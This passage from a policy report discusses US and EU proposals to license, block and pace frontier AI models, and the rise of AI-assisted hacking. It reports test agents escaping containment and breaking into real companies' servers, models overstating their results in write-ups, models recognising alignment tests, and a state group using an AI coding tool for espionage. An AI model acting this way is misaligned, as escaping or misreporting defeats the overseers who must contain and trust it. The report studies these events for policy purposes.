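MONITOR comes closest to the administration's present approach, which Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and it is the only one that would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. SAFE's liability rule would have an immediate use, because it would give a company a claim against the developer of an escaped agent that had broken into the company's servers.

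Hashim and colleagues object most to SAFE's 18-month delay. If the president signed SAFE in March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. The sponsors have a practical reason to allow some delay, because the government must first find evaluators to place inside several companies. But not every rule has to wait for that. Incident reporting, for example, needs far fewer specialists than testing does.

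The row on state law reflects a change made within a few months. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which FRONTIER grew, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws and give Washington the power to block models. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Dropping the override pleases the states but denies developers a single national rulebook, the main thing they hoped to get in return for federal control. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

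### How much danger justifies a block

The strength of a power to block models depends on the test officials must meet before using it. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

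Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, even though it grants a power to block. Because of the word "only" in the bill, officials who can now pressure a company informally would have to satisfy a narrow legal test instead. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as the sensible policies the company had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise it after safety advocates protested.

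The word "imminent" is probably a bigger obstacle than the figure of 50 people, though the figure drew attention. Suppose testers conclude that releasing a model carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack within a year that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, twice the draft's threshold. Yet a lawyer could easily persuade a judge that a 2 per cent chance of an attack within a year is not imminent. Test results are nearly always probabilities of this kind, because testers measure what a model can do but have to guess who will use it and when.

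SAFE's emergency power has a similar limit. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This limit is less of a problem for SAFE because it also has ordinary safety standards, which a model can fail without any emergency. Under Anthropic's draft, the imminent-risk test would be the only ground for a block.

A halt order also works only if the company is technically able to stop the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model, and would require companies to build the technical means to comply.

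### Enforcement in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission supervises these models directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). American officials lack these legal powers, but the Commission will tend to use them after a model has been released, unless the developer consults it early.

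The first big test of the European Commission's powers under the AI Act concerns models that may not have reached the market. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month, over their agents' break-ins during tests. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

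Both sides can cite Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission can point out that the agents broke into real companies. The developers can answer that they meant to run closed simulations, and that the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission has an easier case if the model was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only work done before that point. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Commission could penalise a company for the faults of a product on sale but not for a break-in by the more capable model it was still testing.

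### The case for a licence

Most products go on sale without prior approval, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. Licensing makes sense where the harm could be very large or irreversible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recover records that a criminal has already used the model to steal, nor can it switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A lawsuit also cannot recover more than the company owns, so the threat of being sued gives a developer too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

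Another argument is based on the developers' record. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

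These arguments support different licences for hosted models and models whose weights are released. A developer can offer a hosted model to a few users first, watch their activity, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Releasing the weights is a single irreversible decision, so it calls for considerably more evidence in advance.

### Who would do the reviewing

An approval process helps nobody if its staff cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In a critique of one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a review requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a similar complaint about the July bill, which hardly sets up the new office but gives it duties that include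 licensing the verification organisations, defining when a changed model counts as a new one, reading the incident reports and advising on emergency orders.

The size of the job can be estimated. The average number of reviews under way at any time is the number of models arriving per year multiplied by the length of a review in years:

$$N = \lambda \times T$$

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted a model every two months, the government would receive 30 a year. With 30-day reviews, about 2.5 models would be under review at any time on average (30 × 30/365). If each review took six people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the government would need about 15 reviewers. With the 90-day reviews in the order's earlier draft, it would need about 45. In practice it would need more than these averages, because competitors tend to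 release models close together.

Forty-five specialists is a small staff for a regulator, though it is a lot for the present government. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that still has to be built. The July FRONTIER bill would also have let the new office charge fees to offset some of its costs. The shortage of expertise is therefore mostly a problem of money and hiring, and Congress could fix it in the same law.

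Congress would still have to decide what happens when a review runs late. If the developer may release the model once the deadline passes, a slow regulator approves everything by default, but if the developer must wait, delays can unintentionally shut down the industry. A middle course is to allow a limited release at the deadline unless the regulator makes a specific finding of danger.

### Incumbents and favourites

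Large companies can bear the cost of a licence more easily than small ones, and sometimes welcome licensing for that reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. A size threshold deals with part of the problem. The July FRONTIER bill, for example, placed its verification duty on "very large" frontier developers, which leaves out a start-up that adapts someone else's model.

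Anthropic's leaked draft fits poorly with the theory that incumbents want strict rules to keep out competitors. A company with that aim would ask for a demanding licence, but the draft gave the government a power it could rarely use. It would also have allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Even under that condition, an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Incumbents may have more influence through weak rules and friendly auditors than through barriers to entry.

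Political favouritism worries critics more, and with better reason. Officials who can delay a model can do so because they dislike the company or want something from it. This would be hard to detect in the case of GPT-5.6, because the criteria are secret and the government gave no public reasons, though the case does not show that it happened. The Center for American Progress links OpenAI's compliance to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the administration over a contract for classified work.

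Officials already influence releases without a licensing law, so supporters of licensing reasonably reply that refusing to pass one does not remove this power. A statute could oblige officials to apply a published standard, give written reasons by a fixed date and defend a refusal in court. SAFE's sponsors promise due process as well as strong oversight. Some risk would remain, because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary and judges tend to defer to officials who cite classified evidence. That risk would still be smaller than under an arrangement with no published rules.

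### Defenders who have to wait

The models that attackers want are also the ones that help defenders most. SiliconANGLE reported in June that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. As long as such a model is held back, a hospital's suppliers cannot use it to find flaws.

Order 14409 partly addresses this by giving trusted partners the model before the public gets it. It also directs CISA to make tools, including covered models where appropriate, more accessible to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of flaws. The head start works if attackers have nothing as good in the meantime and defenders can install repairs before the wider release. Neither condition is safe to assume, since repairs can take months and 30 days of government access does not itself repair anything. Anyone who is not a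 trusted partner, such as a small software firm whose code runs in thousands of clinics, gets the model at the same time as attackers.

The length of the delay should therefore depend on the progress of repairs. Officials could hold a model back while partners fix the most serious flaws it has found, and allow its release when further waiting no longer reduces the number left unfixed. A fixed period will be too short for some models and pointless for others.

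### Models that never reach the public

Approval before public release does not prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company. Several of the break-ins in 2026 happened during the developers' own tests. A strict release rule could make the problem worse, because a company waiting for permission to sell a model can keep using it internally, with fewer outsiders watching.

ARI's letter asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. SAFE would have government evaluators test models at both points, while MONITOR requires approval before release. The July version of FRONTIER would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, but not to get approval first.

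Testing models before internal use would require many more reviewers. If each released model had three earlier versions that employees used seriously, the 30 yearly reviews would become 120. At 30 days each, about ten would be under way at any time, and the government would need 60 reviewers. Somebody would also have to define when internal use begins, since engineers run a model many times during training to see whether it works. A workable definition might be that it begins when the developer gives the model access to the internet, to the company's own code or to the training of other models, because its mistakes can then spread beyond the experiment, even if the model isn't for sale.

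## Slowing AI research that is done by AI

Reviewers need time, but AI models that help build their successors may shorten the time between one model and the next. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, above all when AI does the research that improves AI. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks "has time to keep up". He came to this view partly because AI seemed to have advanced much faster since about the summer.

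### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company think of changes to the training method, write the code, test the changes on small models and use whatever works in the next large one. AI agents already do much of the coding. If a stronger model can do more of this work, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of it. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

Whether the process keeps speeding up depends on three links, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sets out for the research group Forethought. A better model supplies more research labour. More labour produces more research, though perhaps not much more if every experiment has to queue for chips. More research produces a better model, though the easy improvements tend to go first. A simple equation combines the three:

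$$g = g_0 \times A^{ps - b}$$

A is the capability of the best model relative to today's, so it is 1 now and 2 after one doubling. It grows at rate g, which starts at g₀. Each doubling of A multiplies research labour by 2^p. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra labour raises research output when the supply of chips stays the same. The number b measures diminishing returns. Each doubling of A makes the next improvement of the same percentage 2^b times harder. Growth speeds up if ps is larger than b and fades if it is smaller.

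Suppose p is 2, b is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. These values are invented, and only s changes between the rows.

| s | ps − b | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 11 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is absurd, so something would stop the process well before then. Most likely s would fall, because labour would grow faster than the supply of chips for experiments. Davidson finds it plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Stronger diminishing returns would have a similar effect. Raising b from 1 to 1.5 turns the top row into the middle one.

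Some training methods also show their full benefit only in very large training runs, so researchers can't discover it in small, cheap ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives the made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. He thinks this slows the loop only a little, but his conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data.

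If AI took over all AI research, progress would become much faster than it is now. Governments would have to deal with that faster pace even if the feedback loop faded and progress never accelerated again.

### Whether research is already speeding up

The most striking evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that,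 which is 7.1 times as fast. One would have expected a slowdown from the standard rules relating loss to compute.

Small drops in the score can bring large gains in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70 to 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

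But ordinary human research could also explain the steep fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, which it had failed to scale up for two years, applied a backlog of human research and used chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation would make the fall a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which fits the idea of a backlog. Broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll,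 2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

The evidence from Anthropic bears more directly on the loop, because METR's staff could look inside the company. Progress there has roughly doubled in speed, and METR guesses that AI caused most of this. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so Davidson now thinks it less likely that chips limit progress so much that extra labour hardly helps. METR also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

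One such alternative comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps just because Anthropic reached the same technique later. Epoch AI likewise found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but an index based on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools showed no change in pace.

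Counting output also has problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents had therefore more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done, though others at METR disagree. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and nothing speeds up that work, even instant coding can only double their output. The discussion of Kwa's post also raises the possibility that faster coding lets people try many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Surveying staff works no better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

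*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, reports a direct test that counts against all this. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

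The test used a single problem, and developers have since released stronger models. But it measured the ability to come up with a good new idea, which counts of code miss. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research by taking over coding and running experiments. It does not settle whether ps is larger than b, but a government doesn't need to know that before it acts, because a doubling of speed already halves the time it has to respond to each new model.

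### Proposals for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter sets no condition that would trigger a slowdown and does not require anyone to stop. Its signatories wanted the tools to exist before anyone needed them. This is sensible, because a government would struggle to invent a way to measure and limit AI research during an emergency.

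Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His November outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The government could block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer with a model much stronger than the last would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. During the wait, the company and outside evaluators could examine the model. The wait itself would not prevent the company from using the model for other work.

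A fixed wait has little effect at today's pace, but it would slow research a great deal if progress kept accelerating. In the top row of the table, the tenth doubling would take about 16 days. If each doubling were one generation of models, a 90-day wait would stretch that to three and a half months. Models could still help build their successors, but however good they became at research, there could be no more than about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

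The phrase "much stronger" is the weak point, because a developer could release a slightly better model to its researchers every fortnight and never trigger the wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, so that small improvements add up. Ninety days may also be too short, since METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

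OpenAI's proposal sets limits by capability instead of time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how developers would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. The advantage is that the length of the delay depends on progress in safety. However, the proposal requires a trustworthy test of that progress, which is getting harder to build. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the setting looks fake.

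The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and would require human oversight. A limit on growth has an advantage over a waiting period because a developer cannot get around it by making one enormous leap. The oversight requirement is harder to judge, because people can oversee research in name only. If each engineer merges eight times as much code and the reviewers work the same hours, each change gets an eighth of the attention it used to. CAISI would have to specify which decisions a person must make, such as whether to start a large training run, and what that person must see first.

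ARI's framework is much milder. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the framework would make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models, giving Washington a closer look at the process. Disclosure cannot slow AI research by itself, but the other proposals need this information. Anthropic removed it from METR's published report for fear of helping competitors. A confidential report to officials would largely avoid that problem.

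### What happened when OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has paused work on its models twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI used the interruption to change how it works, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop the output of a job within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff,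 and another before release.

A frontier developer can stop its most valuable work for eleven days and start again without collapsing. This is useful to know because companies under competitive pressure might have said it was impossible. Stopping also takes engineering, since thousands of training and testing jobs may be running at once and somebody has to be able to find and halt all of them. Even if a halt takes only 35 seconds, agents on a single rack of chips could write another 350,000 tokens before it takes effect, based on the figures given earlier.

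The pauses are weaker evidence about a pause imposed from outside. OpenAI chose when to begin, which work to include and when to resume, and it had a specific fault to repair. Eleven days is also less than a fifth of the shortest wait Amodei has in mind. And halting training doesn't halt research, because employees and agents can keep designing the next method while the training chips sit idle. A law on pacing would have to specify whether it covers large training runs, experiments, or any use of the newest model in research.

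### Rivals, at home and abroad

A company that slows down loses ground to competitors that do not. A law that covers every American developer removes that problem within the United States but not abroad. If foreign developers are six months behind and never wait, two 90-day waits would use up the whole American lead, all else equal.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes instead to combine a limited slowdown with export controls on chips, which also slow rivals, and to seek coordination with China on safety. Followers also learn from the leader's models, so they have less to copy when the leader slows down. And a government gains little from a lead in models that its own companies cannot control. These arguments for slowing down justify waits of a few months better than a pause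 of several years, which would need an agreement that each side can verify.

### Finding a reliable speedometer

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how a limit on pretraining loss could fail. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. A developer that reached the loss limit would therefore put its effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or into finding better training methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.

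Capability tests would catch gains that loss misses, but they become less useful over time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a serious problem for SAFE's growth bounds, because a company could challenge almost any number CAISI picked.

This problem is less serious for a wait, because regulators only have to judge that one model is much stronger than another. They could also use several measures, any one of which would trigger the rule. A developer can hold down its loss while its test scores rise, but it would have more trouble holding down its loss, its scores and the share of research its agents do while making a much better model. Companies would complain about false alarms, but under a 60-day wait, a false alarm would delay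 them by only 60 days.

### Chips that pile up

Chip factories keep working during a pause. A developer that stops training for a year may come back with far more compute, and could then make in one jump the progress it would otherwise have made in several steps. Evaluators would have no intermediate models to study. If gw is right about OpenAI, the sudden fall in loss in 2026 is an example, since it followed two years in which the company had not scaled up its pretraining.

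The size of the effect depends on the length of the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model more than triples each year. As a rough guide, capacity that triples each year grows by about 31 per cent in 90 days and is 27 times as large after three years. Little capacity therefore builds up during each of a series of short pauses, which is an argument for Amodei's version over a long moratorium. A government that wanted a longer pause could limit how much compute a developer may use in its first training runs afterwards, and raise the limit in stages.

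### Who gains from a slower race

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead has an interest in a rule that holds everyone in their present positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

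Whether this rule would do so depends on how Congress writes it. If the wait applied only to models stronger than any that had already been through one, the leader would have to wait first, and its competitors could catch up in the meantime. If it applied to any model much stronger than its developer's last one, it would most burden a small competitor making a big leap, and Sacks would have a strong case. His charge fits the employees' letter less well, because the signatories came from several companies and asked for shared tools instead of a particular rule.

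Karpf draws a different conclusion from the same conflict of interest. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection supports a statute with a public regulator, which Amodei says he wants, although Anthropic's own draft bill is weak. Congress can accept a company's case for pacing, even if the company stands to profit from it, without letting that company write the definitions.

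## Defending computer networks against automated hacking

Attackers adopt new AI models much faster than owners repair vulnerable computers, so defenders already need the time that slower AI research would give them. Most government measures in this area are meant to start repairs earlier or finish them sooner.

### The steps of an attack

A typical break-in has four steps. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. The attacker then builds an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Next, the attacker uses the exploit to get into one computer and looks for passwords and connections that lead to others. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the break-in, such as copying records, locking files for ransom or shutting down a service.

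AI agents have most changed the first two steps, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. An agent can read a great deal of code and check each suspected flaw by running the program. An exploit either works or fails, so an agent can keep trying until one works. Agents can also do much of the third step. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attempts succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

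The last step of an attack has probably changed least. A ransom gang still has to negotiate, collect the money and hide it, and a saboteur still has to understand the target equipment.

### Tests on a practice network

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

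With only ten attempts, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. If it is 30 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the practice network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The result is therefore weak evidence about a large bank with a security team. It is more worrying for a small firm or a clinic, whose network may be about as poorly guarded as the simulated one. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Mythos.

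### The race between patch and attack

Developers fix a flaw by writing a patch, an update that removes it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a flaw in WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. WordPress published an emergency patch on 17 July, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the warning.

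A system is exposed from the moment a working attack exists until its owner installs the patch. Let day 0 be the day of the patch, *a* the day on which attackers first have a working attack, and S(t) the share of systems still unpatched on day t. For N systems, the number open when the attack begins (X) and the total exposure in system-days (E) are

$$X = N \times S(a), \qquad E = N\int_a^{\infty} S(t)\,dt$$

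Suppose there are a million web servers. The owners of half of them take two days on average to patch. Another 30 per cent take a month on average, and the slowest 20 per cent take a year. If the owners in each group patch a constant fraction of their remaining servers per day, then

$$S(t) = 0.5e^{-t/2} + 0.3e^{-t/30} + 0.2e^{-t/365}$$

Before the patch, S is 1. These numbers are invented, but a fast majority and a long slow tail are typical.

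| Case | Servers open when the attack begins | Total exposure, in server-days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack comes 30 days after the patch | 295,000 | 71 million |
| Attack comes 90 minutes after the patch | 984,000 | 83 million |
| Attack comes 4 days before the patch | 1,000,000 | 87 million |
| 90 minutes after, but the fast half patched in secret beforehand | 499,000 | 82 million |
| 90 minutes after, but the slowest group takes 90 days instead of a year | 984,000 | 28 million |

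Faster attackers more than triple the number of servers open at the start but add only 18 per cent to the total exposure. Most of that exposure comes from the slowest fifth of owners, whatever the attackers do. Giving the fast half of owners a secret head start halves the number of servers open at the start and barely changes the total exposure.

The first column matters more against an automated attack, which can try every address on the internet within hours, while the second matters more against a crew that works through victims one at a time or a new criminal who picks up an old exploit months later. AI makes automated attacks easier, but it doesn't eliminate the slower ones. A government that only arranges early warnings for large companies will therefore leave most of the exposure in place.

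### PHP in October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 a developer repairing another problem noticed the first signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it for two years. No one had found a way to attack it, each possible repair risked breaking other people's software, and the small team, which decided by consensus, kept stopping and restarting the work. The foundation, which pays several of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

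The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme to find flaws in widely used software. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. If three groups could reach one old flaw within two weeks, criminals with similar tools might have done so.

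The developers then spent ten weeks preparing in secret. They publish PHP as source code, which other organisations package for their own users, so a patch goes through several groups before it reaches a server. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team gave distributors the patch early, helped prepare patches for versions it no longer supports, and worked with firewall companies to block attacks on unpatched sites. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' official reference numbers leaked. One distributor, Chainguard, then published its patched software more than six hours before the others. The official patches came out on 21 October.

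Attackers had started exploiting the pair of flaws, which researchers had named PHP2Shell, earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day, according to figures in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

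But the model's clock starts only when an attempt succeeds, and most of these failed. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful break-in by 22 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation four days later, when a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 working intrusions on decoy servers that he had set up to be unusually easy to attack. One security company withdrew a statement linking an intrusion at a European government agency to PHP. The firm Trail of Bits had not released its exploit, which its chief executive called "production-grade", meaning that it worked on ordinary servers under load.

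Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether October was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The owners who rushed to patch were right to, given what they knew, because one research team had built an exploit in less than a day and nobody could tell how soon criminals would follow. The flaw was hard to exploit, which gave owners more time to patch. In the invented example, only 492,000 of the million servers would still be unpatched five days after the release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the secret preparation and luck, which seems fair, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

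Earlier in the year, a flaw that was easier to exploit did much more damage. It was in cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage websites, and it let anyone log in as an administrator. cPanel's makers disclosed it on 28 April. Two days later, at least 44,000 internet addresses were probably compromised, according to Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that tracks attacks. Shadowserver counted machines that had begun attacking its decoys, and its notice did not attribute the attacks to AI. The case shows how many machines criminals can take over in a couple of days when an exploit is simple and reliable.

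Some websites will keep running unpatched versions of PHP for years. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that about 30 per cent of the WordPress sites it studied ran a currently patched version. The most common version had been out of support since November 2022. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that this version and other old ones get no official fix for the October flaws. Some owners can get an unofficial fix from whoever packages their software, but they have to know that they need it. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers released seven more critical fixes on 19 November. One of them completed an October fix, so even owners who had already patched had to do so again.

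### How Mythos changed policy in Washington

The US Treasury had little to do with AI policy before April 2026, but became involved within weeks because of Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called its abilities a "step function change" (a sudden jump) and pressed for faster action on risks to banks and other critical infrastructure. Horizon reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined meetings with Bessent and Anthropic about the response. She reportedly favoured the voluntary approach that Executive Order 14409 took in June. David Sacks reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the order.

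The order came about two months after the event, which is quick by government standards. Its narrow focus on hacking reflects the model that prompted it. Horizon mentions that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many experts doubt it. If Ball is right, the government will have to improvise again, with different agencies.

Besides the review of covered models, the order and its companion memorandum set out several defensive measures. These make more sense given what happened to PHP.

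### A clearinghouse for flaws

The order puts the Treasury in charge of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", with the NSA and CISA as advisers. The clearinghouse is meant to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, confirm which reported flaws are real, and decide which patches need to go out first.

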